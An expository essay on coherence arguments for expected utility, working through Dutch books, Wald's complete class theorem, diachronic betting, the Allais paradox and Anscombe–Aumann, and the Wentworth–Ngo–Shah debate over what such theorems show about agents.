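Avoiding sure loss is also a harsh standard for beliefs about mathematics and logic. Suppose an agent can't tell whether a long formula is a logical truth and gives it a probability of 0.5. If the formula is a logical truth, anyone who buys a $1 ticket on it from the agent for $0.50 is certain to gain $0.50. The agent has broken the law that logical truths have probability 1, although 0.5 may be the most sensible estimate for someone who hasn't found a proof.

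Yudkowsky's version of the coin example doesn't require two-sided prices. An agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts. It ends up trading one apple for 0.8 apples however the coin lands, which is a loss as long as it prefers more apples to fewer. But the example assumes, as Yudkowsky says, that the agent multiplies values by weights and adds up the results. It shows that the weights must not add up to more than 1, but not why an agent should use weights in the first place.

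Many philosophers respond to these difficulties by treating the bookmaker as an illustration of inconsistency. On their reading, the agent that prices Ann and Bob at $0.30 each and "Ann or Bob" at $0.50 has put two different values on the same thing, which would be a fault even if there were no bookmakers. Demski accepts this reading in *Complete Class* but finds it unsatisfying. Believing something isn't the same as being willing to bet on it, and he sees no practical reason for an agent to adjust its real decisions to suit imaginary bets. He prefers Wald's theorem, which involves no opponent and instead shows that the agent could have followed a better policy.

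### Wald's theorem with two states

In the simplest case, the agent observes nothing before choosing a policy, and the world is in one of two states. Policy A yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, written (10, 0). Policy B yields (0, 10), and policy C yields (4, 4).

Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B dominates C, because the average payoff is (5, 5), which is higher than C's payoff in both states. Neither A nor B alone dominates C, since each does worse than C in one of the states.

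No expected-utility maximiser would choose C. If the agent gives the first state a probability of p, A is worth 10p and B is worth 10(1 − p), so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more, while C is worth only 4.

Now replace C with a policy D that pays (7, 7). Tossing a coin between A and B no longer beats it. D is the best policy whenever

$$7\ge 10p \quad\text{and}\quad 7\ge 10(1-p)$$

which means whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that gives the first state a probability of 0.8 should choose A, which is then worth 8.

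Wald's theorem generalises these examples. Roughly, a policy is undominated exactly when some prior over the states makes it the best one. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between two policies gives a point on the line between them, so A, B, D and their mixtures fill a triangle. Any policy that dominated D would be above it, to the right of it, or both. Since D is undominated, the triangle contains no such point.

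When two regions without dents or holes don't overlap, one can draw a straight line between them. Here the line passes through D, with the triangle on or below it and everything that would dominate D on or above it. A line like this can't slope upwards, so we can write it as

$$p\,x+(1-p)\,y=7$$

where x and y are the payoffs in the two states and p is between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the expected utility of a policy that pays (x, y), for an agent that gives the first state a probability of p. Every available policy is on or below the line, so none has an expected utility above 7. The slope of the line has supplied a prior that makes D best.

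Because D is a corner of the triangle, we can tilt the line in either direction until it runs along an edge. It reaches A when p is 0.7 and B when p is 0.3. A policy in the middle of one of these edges is best for only one prior. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between D and A gets (8.5, 3.5) on average, which is best only if p is exactly 0.7. No line works for C, because any downward or level line through (4, 4) has (5, 5) above it. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more states it becomes a hyperplane.

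The version Demski proves requires finitely many states, observations and actions, and he warns that the case for Bayesian reasoning is weaker when their numbers are unlimited. His essay first claimed that every undominated policy is best under some prior that gives every state a nonzero probability. A reader replied with a counterexample in which a forecaster states a probability q for heads and loses (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Always saying zero is undominated, because it loses nothing on tails and every other forecast loses something there. But it is best only for someone who is certain of tails and so rules out heads.

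The counterexample works only because she can choose from infinitely many forecasts. The edge of the achievable region is then a curve that becomes level exactly at her policy. With finitely many actions, the region has straight edges, and we can always tilt the line slightly so that every state gets some probability.

Conversely, any policy that is best for a prior giving every state some chance is undominated, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher average under that prior. This guarantee fails for priors that rule states out. An agent certain of the first state would be indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 5), even though the second dominates the first.

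An observer who knows the payoffs and sees an agent choose D can't conclude that the agent assigns the first state a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, because an agent that had no probabilities and always picked the policy with the best worst case would also choose D. Another reader made the same objection to Demski more generally, saying that showing a choice maximises some weighted sum doesn't show that the agent made it by maximising one, and Demski agreed.

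The theorem also does not rule out agents that ignore their own beliefs. If an agent is 99% sure of the first state and chooses B, it expects to get 0.1 when it could have expected 9.9. Its policy is still undominated, because nothing does better in the second state.

### What the theorem is given

Observations bring in a new ingredient. Suppose the owner of a mine can dig, which is worth 10 if there is ore and 0 if there isn't, or sell the mine, which is worth 4 in either case. Before deciding, she gets a report from a test drill. If there is ore, the report is good 80% of the time. If there is none, it is good 20% of the time. She has four policies that don't involve tossing a coin:

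| Policy | Average payoff if there is ore | Average payoff if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Always dig | 10 | 0 |
| Always sell | 4 | 4 |
| Dig after a good report, sell after a bad one | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Dig after a bad report, sell after a good one | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Whether or not there is ore, an owner who digs only after bad reports does worse than one who digs only after good reports, so her policy is a mistake however likely ore is. The undominated policies also use the report as Bayes' rule requires. If the owner starts with a probability of ¼ for ore, a good report raises it to about 0.57, so digging is worth 5.7 and she should dig. A bad report lowers it to about 0.08, and she should sell.

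Wentworth recommended theorems of this kind because they derive the agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. Here the probability of ore is derived, but we had to supply the 80% and the 20%. If someone had wired the drill backwards, so that good reports came 20% of the time when there was ore and 80% when there wasn't, the last two rows of the table would change places, and we would be wrong to fault the owner who digs after bad reports.

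The theorem also requires the agent's coin to have known probabilities. Policy C was dominated only because tossing a fair coin between A and B gives 5 on average. Any single toss gives 10 or 0, so half the time the agent gets less than the 4 it would have got from C. The "sure loss" from choosing C is therefore a loss of expected utility in every state. To agree that the coin toss's (5, 5) is better than C's (4, 4), the agent must already judge gambles with known odds by their expected utility, as it would if it satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

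Finally, the theorem requires the payoffs to be utilities from the start. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) counts this against the theorem as a justification for having a utility function. Giving every result a number also presupposes that the agent can compare any two results, which some critics reject. The prior also depends on how we scale the utilities in each state. If we double the payoffs in the first state, policies A, B and D have payoffs (20, 0), (0, 10) and (14, 7), and D is best for priors between about 0.18 and 0.54 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. Savage faced the same difficulty with the husband who cared less about money if his wife died.

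Demski considered it a flaw that an argument for using probabilities took some probabilities as given, and he tried to remove them. For the observations, he simply made the errors part of the state. The mine then has four possible states, such as "there is ore and the report is bad", and each determines what the report will be.

This works, but the theorem now rules out much less. If we list the states as ore with a good report, ore with a bad one, no ore with a good one and no ore with a bad one, the owner who digs after bad reports gets payoffs of (4, 10, 4, 0). The owner who digs after good reports gets (10, 4, 0, 4). Neither policy dominates the other. The first owner's policy is best for a prior of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, under which the drill is usually wrong. Without the 80% and the 20%, we can conclude that she must distrust the drill, but we can no longer call her policy a mistake.

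Dropping the assumption that the utilities and the coin's chances are given takes more work, and Demski only sketches how to do it. He begins with an agent that only ranks actions within each state, and uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to turn each ranking into utilities. He then makes the coin tosses part of the state too, and argues that the independence axiom follows from avoiding dominated policies. To do without continuity, he relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato, which requires allowing some utilities to be infinite. Pivato's theorem is about separable preferences, and separability is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, so the sketch replaces assumed probabilities with an assumption about preferences.

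### Bets on what one will believe later

The mine owner planned her response before she heard the report. It is harder to show that she should stick to the plan afterwards. Dutch books seem to offer an argument for doing so, because they also apply to conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a match will be cancelled if it rains.

Suppose an agent values a $1 ticket on rain at $0.60 and a $1 ticket on the match being cancelled, refunded if it doesn't rain, at $0.70. The probability of rain and a cancelled match should then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the agent values a $1 ticket on both at $0.20. At these prices, Yudkowsky has an opponent sell the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third. The agent loses $4 if it doesn't rain and $1 if it does, whether or not the match is cancelled.

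All of these bets take place today, so they settle what the agent should pay now for a ticket that counts only if it rains, but not what it should pay tomorrow, after seeing the rain, for an ordinary ticket on the cancellation. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with first pointing this out, in 1967. If the agent's new beliefs obey the laws of probability, no set of bets made at the new prices guarantees a loss, however the agent arrived at those beliefs.

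The philosopher David Lewis connected the two days by letting the bookmaker return on the second. Suppose the agent's price for a ticket on the cancellation will be $0.50 after it sees rain, instead of $0.70. Today the bookmaker sells the agent the conditional ticket for $0.70 and a small ticket that costs $0.12 and pays $0.20 if it rains. If it stays dry, the agent gets its $0.70 back and loses the $0.12. If it rains, the agent gains $0.08 on the small ticket but loses $0.20 on the conditional ticket, which the bookmaker buys back for $0.50. Either way, the agent loses $0.12. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar example with three wagers, the last made only after the evidence is in, and the agent loses two cents.

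Demski argues in *Radical Probabilism* that this gives the bookmaker an unfair advantage. In an ordinary Dutch book, the bookmaker knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't, but here he has to know today that the agent's price will fall. If it rose to $0.90, he would have to pay $0.20 more for the conditional ticket than he sold it for, and the agent would profit. The argument therefore applies only to agents whose changes of mind are predictable. Such agents should plan to adopt their present conditional probabilities when the evidence comes in, which is called conditioning. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) likewise describes Lewis's conclusion as a rule about how an agent ought to plan to update.

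The theorems behind the argument also need assumptions about the evidence. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that they restrict what evidence the agent might receive. Conditioning itself requires the agent to become certain of something, and Richard Jeffrey doubted that this ever happens. Someone who glances at a cloth in dim light may end up 80% sure that it is red without being able to name anything they are now certain of. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If the probability of B changes to q, the new probability of any other proposition A is

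$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=q\,P(A\mid B)+(1-q)\,P(A\mid \text{not } B)$$

For example, suppose the observer thinks the cloth is 90% likely to be the host's coat if it is red and 10% likely if it isn't. After the glance, the probability that it is the host's coat is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When q is 1, the rule is ordinary conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule still assumes that the glance leaves the conditional probabilities, 90% and 10%, unchanged. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* reports that Jeffrey didn't think this assumption held in general either. Under his position, which he called radical probabilism, an agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability at each moment, but the agent may change them in ways that no fixed rule describes.

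Demski found this uninteresting until he thought about agents with limited time to think. An agent may work through a calculation, observe nothing new, and finish with quite different probabilities. It couldn't have planned the change, because it would have had to do the calculation to foresee the result.

Demski concludes that an agent may change its mind in any particular way but must still settle down eventually. Suppose its probability for a proposition swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from the agent for $0.45 whenever its price is low and sell the ticket back for $0.55 whenever its price is high, making $0.10 each time. The proof belongs to the theory of logical induction, where the bookmaker doesn't need a guaranteed profit on each bet, only winnings that can grow without limit.

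Ordinary conditioning can fail this test. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time, and gives them equal probability. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the agent returns to even odds, and the next toss raises its probability for one of the hypotheses to ⅔, so its probabilities never settle. A defender of conditioning can say that the agent was certain the coin wasn't fair, so it has no reason to prepare for this case. Demski replies that no agent can fit the whole real world into its hypotheses, so it should have a way of coping when none of them is true.

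An observer who sees an agent's betting prices move for no visible reason therefore can't conclude that the agent is incoherent. It may have been thinking or received information the observer didn't.

### A betting condition equivalent to expected utility

De Finetti's bets constrain an agent's beliefs but not how it chooses between prizes. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, uses a related condition to derive the whole of expected utility in Savage's framework. Cassese starts with the utility u of each outcome and the value V that the agent places on each act when choosing, before it knows the state. The paper then asks what condition on V and u guarantees that V is the act's expected utility.

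The condition concerns what Cassese calls psychological gambles, tacit bets an agent makes with itself about how a result will compare with a standard it has in mind. Formally, a gamble assigns a finite number of acts weights that add up to at most 1. Its value beforehand is the weighted sum of the acts' values V. Its yield in each state is the weighted sum of the utilities u of what the acts produce there. Cassese calls V and u coherent with each other if a gamble that yields at least as much as another in every state never has a lower value beforehand.

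The policies from Wald's theorem show how an agent might fail to be coherent. Baccelli's cautious agent, for example, judges each act by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities. If its probabilities for the first state run from 0.3 to 0.7, it values (10, 0) at 3, (0, 10) at 3 and (4, 4) at 4. It values a gamble with equal chances of the first two acts at 3, below the third act, even though the gamble yields 5 on average in either state and the third act yields only 4. The agent's V therefore isn't coherent with u.

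Cassese proves that, given a continuity axiom and a mild assumption about which acts exist, V and u are coherent with each other if and only if there is a probability m over the states such that, for every act f,

$$V(f)=\int u(f)\,dm$$

The integral is the expected utility of f. Without the continuity axiom, the formula has an extra term for acts with unbounded utilities, and Cassese likens this term to a bubble in a financial market. The assumption about acts is much weaker than Savage's. It requires two acts with constant outcomes, one better than the other, and some combinations of these with other acts.

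Cassese also finds that the cautious agent satisfies a weaker version of the condition, which has to hold only when the better gamble is simple, involving at most one act whose outcome varies. V can then be the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, which is how the cautious agent values acts. Cassese interprets the agent's departures from full coherence as a result of the difficulty of dealing with complicated gambles.

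Cassese's argument doesn't involve money, but it borrows techniques from the theory of asset prices, where the corresponding fault is an opportunity for riskless profit. Like Wald, Cassese takes the utilities u of outcomes as given. Cassese also takes the numbers V as given, although a further theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's ranking of acts allows a V coherent with u. Cassese suggests that keeping V and u separate suits situations in which one party chooses and another judges the consequences. An observer assessing a program is in a similar position, because he has to supply u himself before he can test whether the program's V is coherent with it.

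The cautious agent could object that (10, 0) and (0, 10) offset each other, because one pays exactly when the other doesn't. If it applied its worst-case rule to the combination as a whole, it would value the combination at 5 and agree that it is better than (4, 4). It fails the test because Cassese's definition makes a combination worth the weighted sum of its parts' values. The bookmaker relied on a similar assumption when he expected an agent that had just bought a ticket on heads to pay its usual price for tails.

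## Whether the two treatments differ, and what modelling the world first settles

Since 2019 Wentworth has argued that critics of coherence attack the wrong theorem. In an online exchange that year, he claimed that most people who object to utility functions know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He thought their objections to it were often correct but did not affect Dutch books, Wald's theorem or the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which derives a set of probabilities from the assumption that a market offers no riskless profit. If he is right, much of Ngo's criticism of coherence does not apply to these other arguments for it.

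### Where the probabilities are

Wentworth distinguishes the two treatments by what the agent compares. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it compares lotteries whose odds are given as part of its environment. A Bayesian agent compares options without given odds, such as digging the mine or selling it, and has to work out for itself how likely each result is.

Wentworth therefore expected evolution or training to push systems towards choosing as if they had their own probabilities and maximised expected utility by those. He did not expect a push towards maximising expected utility over lotteries with given probabilities, because few things outside a casino have objective odds.

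He also doubted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem. He counted only two of its four axioms, completeness and the ban on cyclic preferences, as conditions that an agent is worse off for violating, and neither mentions probability. The step from utility to expected utility requires the independence axiom. Another participant in the exchange replied that independence looks like a coherence condition too, since an agent that violates it can also lose money. Allais devised the standard example.

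### The switch that an agent pays to throw twice

Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) gives a version with simple numbers. There are two choices, one between 1A and 1B and the other between 2A and 2B:

| Option | Prize | Chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | Certain |
| 1B | $27,000 | 33/34 |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% |
| 2B | $27,000 | 33% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these preferences require

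$$u(\$24{,}000)>\tfrac{33}{34}\,u(\$27{,}000)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.34\,u(\$24{,}000)<0.33\,u(\$27{,}000)$$

Dividing the second inequality by 0.34 gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function satisfies both, even for a person who cares much less about the last $3,000 than about the first.

The preferences violate independence because 2A is a 34% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33). Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that this step also assumes the agent treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. Without that assumption, the choices still conflict with expected utility, but we can't attribute the conflict to independence in particular. Mongin also argues that Allais offered the example in 1952 and 1953 to argue that a rational person may choose this way, not to report a common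 mistake.

Yudkowsky describes a game in which these preferences lead to a loss. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if the result is above 34. Otherwise, the payout five minutes later depends on a switch, which starts at A. If the switch is at A, the player receives $24,000. If it is at B, someone rolls a 34-sided die, and the player receives $27,000 unless it shows 34.

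Before noon the agent faces 2A if it leaves the switch at A and 2B if it moves it to B, so it pays a penny to move it. If the die then shows 12, the agent faces a choice between 1A and 1B and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, so it has spent two pennies and the switch is where it started.

One reader of the essay objected that he would never pay the first penny, because he knew what he would want after noon and would leave the switch at A. Foresight does protect an agent from this particular loss, but the agent's preferences among the four lotteries still violate independence.

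Wentworth objected instead that the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom isn't a real coherence condition. He called it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that usually refers to the condition Sen's polite guest violated. He argued that the agent is sure to lose only if the stated probabilities are correct. If someone believes that throwing the switch changes the odds enough to be worth a penny, the dispute is only about whose probabilities fit the results better.

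Wentworth compared this with finance. Arbitrage is a guaranteed profit, like that of the bookmaker who bought tickets on both heads and tails for a total of $0.90. A trader might instead pay $0.50 for a ticket because his model gives it a 60% chance of paying $1. On average, he makes $0.10 if the model is right and loses $0.10 if the true chance is 40%. Traders call this kind of bet statistical arbitrage. In Wentworth's view, the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in the 1990s showed that statistical arbitrage isn't arbitrage.

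The comparison fits Yudkowsky's game less well than it seems to. If the first die ends the game, the agent has lost a penny by moving the switch. If the game continues, it has lost two and gets the $24,000 it would have had anyway. Leaving the switch alone is better in both cases, whatever the odds on the two dice, as long as moving the switch doesn't change them. An agent that thinks the dice are loaded still won't pay twice if it maximises expected utility by its own probabilities. The setting matters only if the game continues, so learning that it has continued gives the agent no reason to change its mind about the setting.

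Wentworth's exception is therefore real but narrow. Suppose the agent thinks that having the switch at B at noon raises the chance of the game continuing from 34% to 50%. Moving the switch there and back then costs at most two pennies and adds 16 percentage points to the agent's chance of getting $24,000, a gain worth $3,840 on average. An observer who trusted the stated odds would wrongly conclude that the agent was wasting its money.

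### The same choices without any odds

It would help Wentworth if the Allais choices caused trouble only in the older theorem, but they also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Allais's original prizes were in millions of francs. One can replace his probabilities with a draw from 100 numbered tickets and list what each option pays:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
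| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais thought that a very prudent person would take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where both options in each choice pay the same amount. By the sure-thing principle, that shared amount can't affect which option is better. This argument holds however likely each ticket is, so even an agent that suspects the draw is rigged in favour of ticket 1 can't have both preferences and satisfy Savage's postulates.

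So one famous objection to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to a Bayesian theorem too. Anyone who sides with Allais has to reject both.

Theorists have confused these two conditions from the start. According to Mongin, Savage presented a draft of his theory at the 1952 conference in Paris where the Americans and the French argued about expected utility. Mongin adds that participants often overlooked the difference between Savage's principle and the older axiom. Allais directed his example at "Savage's independence principle", although the lotteries in the example had stated probabilities.

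### One trusted coin

The other participant in Wentworth's exchange replied more generally that the older theorem requires only one source of uncertainty with known odds, such as a coin that has come up heads about half the time over many thousands of tosses. Repeated tosses of the coin can produce a lottery with almost any probability. For example, three tosses have eight equally likely results, so a ticket that wins on five of them has a 62.5% chance of winning.

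An observer can then use the coin to measure the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B. If it is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with a 60% chance and B otherwise, and a bet that gives A if it rains and B if it doesn't, then its probability for rain must be 60%. On this view, a Bayesian agent first finds its probabilities and then uses them exactly as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The critic admitted that this might be less satisfying philosophically than deriving probabilities from scratch, but didn't think the flaw was fatal.

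In 1963, the statistician Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes this reply exact. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes their idea as using objective probabilities to measure subjective ones. Anscombe and Aumann distinguished roulette lotteries, which have known odds, from horse lotteries, whose prizes depend on something like a race. The prize for each result is a roulette lottery.

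They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility when choosing among roulette lotteries, whether the prizes are ordinary ones or tickets on the race. Two more assumptions connect the two sets of preferences. Improving the prize for one result of the race never makes a ticket worse, and the agent doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

The proof is easy to follow with weather in place of horses. Suppose the agent values $100 at 1, $40 at 0.6 and $0 at 0. It considers a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as good as a 70% chance of $100, and a ticket that pays $100 if it's dry as good as a 30% chance of $100. How much does the agent value a deal that gives it $40 if it rains and a 25% chance of $100 if it's dry?

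We can replace the $40 with a 60% chance of $100, which the agent finds equally good. It now has a 60% chance of $100 in rain and a 25% chance in dry weather. Spinning the wheel first can produce the same chances. Let the wheel give the agent the rain ticket 60% of the time, the dry ticket 25% of the time and nothing otherwise. Since the agent doesn't care about the order, this is worth the same to it:

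$$0.6\times 0.7+0.25\times 0.3=0.495$$

This is the expected utility of the original bet, with 0.7 and 0.3 as the probabilities of rain and dry weather. If the two chances add up to more than 100%, we can halve both before spinning the wheel and then double the answer.

The order of events also forces the two numbers to add up to 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the rain ticket or the dry ticket. Whatever the weather, the agent then has a 50% chance of holding the winning ticket, so the arrangement must be worth 0.5. It is also worth half the value of the rain ticket plus half the value of the dry ticket, so the two values must add up to 1. An agent that valued the tickets at 0.7 and 0.5 would have to value the same arrangement at both 0.5 and 0.6.

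Theorists now mostly use Peter Fishburn's 1970 version, which puts the axioms directly on preferences among acts whose outcomes are lotteries. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes several of these axioms as analogues of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They yield a single probability function even with finitely many states, so they don't require splitting events into infinitely many pieces, as Savage's axioms do.

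The assumption about order rules out some agents that aren't obviously foolish. Baccelli's cautious agent, with probabilities for rain from 0.4 to 0.6, values the rain ticket and the dry ticket at 0.4 each, since it assumes the worst. If the coin is tossed before the weather is known, the agent gets one of these tickets, worth 0.4 either way. If the coin is tossed afterwards, the agent has a 50% chance of winning whatever the weather, worth 0.5. It prefers the second arrangement because the two tickets hedge each other. Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain that the economist David Schmeidler built a theory of such preferences by requiring independence only for acts that can't hedge one another.

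The agent must also consider the coin unrelated to the event. Bastianello and Vergopoulos show this with a simpler construction of their own, which uses only bets that pay either a fixed prize or nothing. One of their axioms requires that if the agent finds a bet on rain as good as a bet on a particular result of the wheel, it still does when both bets pay only if a second, independent spin succeeds. An agent might violate this axiom if it suspected that the croupier cheats when it rains.

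The theorem supports Wentworth's critic on the mathematics. But it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among roulette lotteries, so it gives no reason why an agent should. *Bayes Without Bernoulli* uses a randomising device to derive an agent's probabilities without assuming or implying that the agent maximises expected utility. A person could therefore have a definite probability for rain, revise it properly, and still choose 1A and 2B. That person would have incoherent preferences despite having beliefs that are coherent in de Finetti's sense.

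The coin isn't essential either. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) defines mixtures of acts in terms of the agent's own preferences. These have the same algebraic properties as mixtures made with a roulette wheel, so theorists can state the same kinds of axiom without objective odds. Both routes can therefore end in the same description of the agent, though they differ in what an observer has to assume about the agent beforehand.

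### Systems that have no separate beliefs

Wentworth found his critic's argument useful and restated it using an agent with two parts. One part estimates probabilities, and the other uses them to choose in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. An outsider with a source of quantum randomness could design bets to which the first part assigns any probability the outsider likes, and so test the second part on its own. We could even treat the first part as belonging to the agent's environment.

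But the Bayesian theorems show only that an agent acts as if it had probabilities. Its mechanism need not contain one part for inference and another for decisions, and Wentworth gave the Kalman filter as an example. This is a method for tracking a quantity, such as an aircraft's height, from noisy measurements. If the height drifts slowly and at random, the filter corrects its estimate after each reading by the rule

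$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+K\,(\text{reading}-\text{old estimate})$$

If the old estimate is 1,000 metres, the reading is 1,030 and K is one third, the new estimate is 1,010. Bayes' rule gives the same estimate when the errors follow a bell curve and K reflects how reliable the readings are compared with the old estimate. In steady conditions K settles at a fixed value, so the device only has to subtract, multiply and add.

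Now suppose the aircraft's control signal is always c times the estimate. Multiplying the rule by c gives

$$\text{new signal}=\text{old signal}+K\,(c\times\text{reading}-\text{old signal})$$

The device now turns readings into signals without an estimate in between. It behaves as if it had beliefs about its height, but no component holds them. Engineers don't have to keep the filter and the controller separate, but they often do, so this isn't the clearest possible case.

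This reply doesn't refute Anscombe and Aumann, whose theorem is only about preferences. If a system can choose between a bet on a coin and a bet on the weather, an observer can measure its probabilities without examining its internals. But that choice can be hard to offer. Nobody can sell the autopilot a lottery ticket. An experimenter can give a rat a lever that delivers food on 60% of presses, but the rat has to discover the rate by pressing, and what it learns may correspond to 50% or 80%. Although the experimenter knows the odds, the rat faces what Anscombe and Aumann call a horse lottery, a gamble whose probabilities aren't given.

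Wentworth preferred to find probabilities without a coin, and pointed to stock options, which give their owners the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a share will be worth $90, $100 or $110 next month. An option to buy it for $90 costs $11, an option to buy it for $100 costs $3, and interest is negligible. A trader who buys one $90 option and sells two $100 options pays a net $5. He collects $10 if the share is worth $100 and nothing otherwise. The market price of $10 in that case is therefore $5, which implies that the case has a probability of 0.5.

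Bayesian theorems do much the same thing with the trades an agent accepts, but they also have the problem of the husband whose wife was ill. Investors may pay more for money that arrives in a bad month, so the 0.5 combines how likely the price is with how useful the money would be. Wentworth conceded that existing coherence theorems are weak and that in practice people usually rely on outside information to set an agent's probabilities. He still wanted a theorem that would make precise the claim that a bacterium approximately maximises expected utility and a rock doesn't. The older theorem can't explain why anything in nature should have a part that estimates probabilities.

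### Ngo's objections, starting from states

When Ngo revised *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, he added the objection that real agents choose under uncertainty, not between lotteries with known probabilities. This is the objection Wentworth answers best. Savage's theorem requires no known probabilities, and Anscombe and Aumann's requires them only for the roulette wheel. But an observer still has to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state in order to recover a single set of probabilities from the agent's preferences.

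The complaint that the choices are hypothetical is harder to answer. Ngo pointed out that nobody can watch an agent choose a lottery, receive one outcome, and then choose again from the same position. Someone who has just won a million dollars, for example, will probably care less about the next prize. The problem is worse for Savage's theorem, which also requires preferences about acts that nobody could perform.

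Wald's theorem requires less, because it compares an agent's policy only with the other available policies. But a policy includes responses to evidence that never arrives. If the mine owner gets a good report and digs, she may have been following the report, or she may have planned to dig regardless of it. To find out, the observer would need to see her with a hundred similar mines while her wealth and opinions stayed much the same. If the agent is a program, he can restart saved copies of it. Starting from states therefore reduces the problem for agents whose situation can be repeated, but does little for an agent that acts once.

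How to describe outcomes is still an open choice. Another reader of *The Allais Paradox* suggested that a person who takes 1B and wins nothing will know that the other choice would have won, but someone who loses with 2B can say that he would probably have lost anyway. If so, winning nothing after 1B is a different outcome from winning nothing after 2B. If $27,000 has a utility of 1, $24,000 has 0.96, ordinary nothing has 0, and nothing after turning down a certain $24,000 has −1, then 1B is worth 33/34 − 1/34, or about 0.94, which is less than the 0.96 for 1A. Option 2A is worth about 0.326 and 2B is worth 0.33, so the usual choices, 1A and 2B, now maximise expected utility.

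The same redescription works on the table of tickets, because the two risky options no longer give the same outcome on ticket 1. It is awkward in Savage's framework, because his theory would require an act that yields "nothing, after turning down a certain 100 million" on every ticket, even if nobody had offered the 100 million. That may make a theorist reluctant to use the description, but it isn't evidence about whether the person feels the regret.

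Ngo observed that no coherence condition forbids an agent from caring enormously about the exact pattern of static on a television or the timing of rustling leaves. Savage's postulates don't forbid it either. To apply them, the observer must also decide which states the agent distinguishes, and Ellsberg's urn example shows how adding one state can reverse the verdict on whether the agent is coherent.

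Ngo's last objection, that some prior will excuse any behaviour, has force because Wentworth recommends that we stop assuming the agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent that wants money chooses a 30% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $100. If it agrees with those probabilities, it is incoherent. But if it chooses a bet that pays $100 on fog over one that pays $100 on rain, and we don't assume how likely it thinks each is, we can conclude only that it thinks fog is more likely.

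Several bets on the same events can restore some of this power. Suppose the agent would rather get $100 if it rains than if it is foggy, and would also rather get $100 if it doesn't rain than if it isn't foggy. The first preference requires the agent to think rain is more likely than fog, and the second requires it to think rain is less likely, so no probabilities for the weather fit both.

Even so, the agent might suspect that the bookmaker will refuse to pay on any bet that mentions fog. An observer can test for that suspicion with more bets, but the agent might have a stranger suspicion about those. The observer will usually reach a point where the remaining excuses for the agent's choices are too far-fetched to take seriously, but this depends on his own judgement about which priors are reasonable, which no theorem can replace. In an ordinary record, where each choice concerns new events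 and follows new evidence, he may never reach that point.

### Shah's reply

In a later review of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth noted that the essay never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He predicted that two of the essay's best-known critics would state their objections very differently if they thought about the theorems it did rely on. Shah, one of the two critics, answered that he had read the essay carefully and that his objection stood. He said he had discussed the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because it is the best understood and, in his experience, the one that people working on AI most often misuse. He was about 98% confident that no other coherence theorem would change his view.

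One can check this by moving his twitching robot into Savage's framework, again with a utility of 1 for trajectories in which it moves as it actually did and 0 for the rest. What it did then yields 1 in every state, so for any probabilities P,

$$EU(\text{what it did})=\sum_s P(s)\times 1=1$$

The robot's act yields 1 in every state, and every other act yields 0. The robot's behaviour is therefore best under every prior, and it is undominated in Wald's sense because nothing can score above 1 in any state. Deriving the probabilities instead of assuming them makes no difference, since the construction never uses them.

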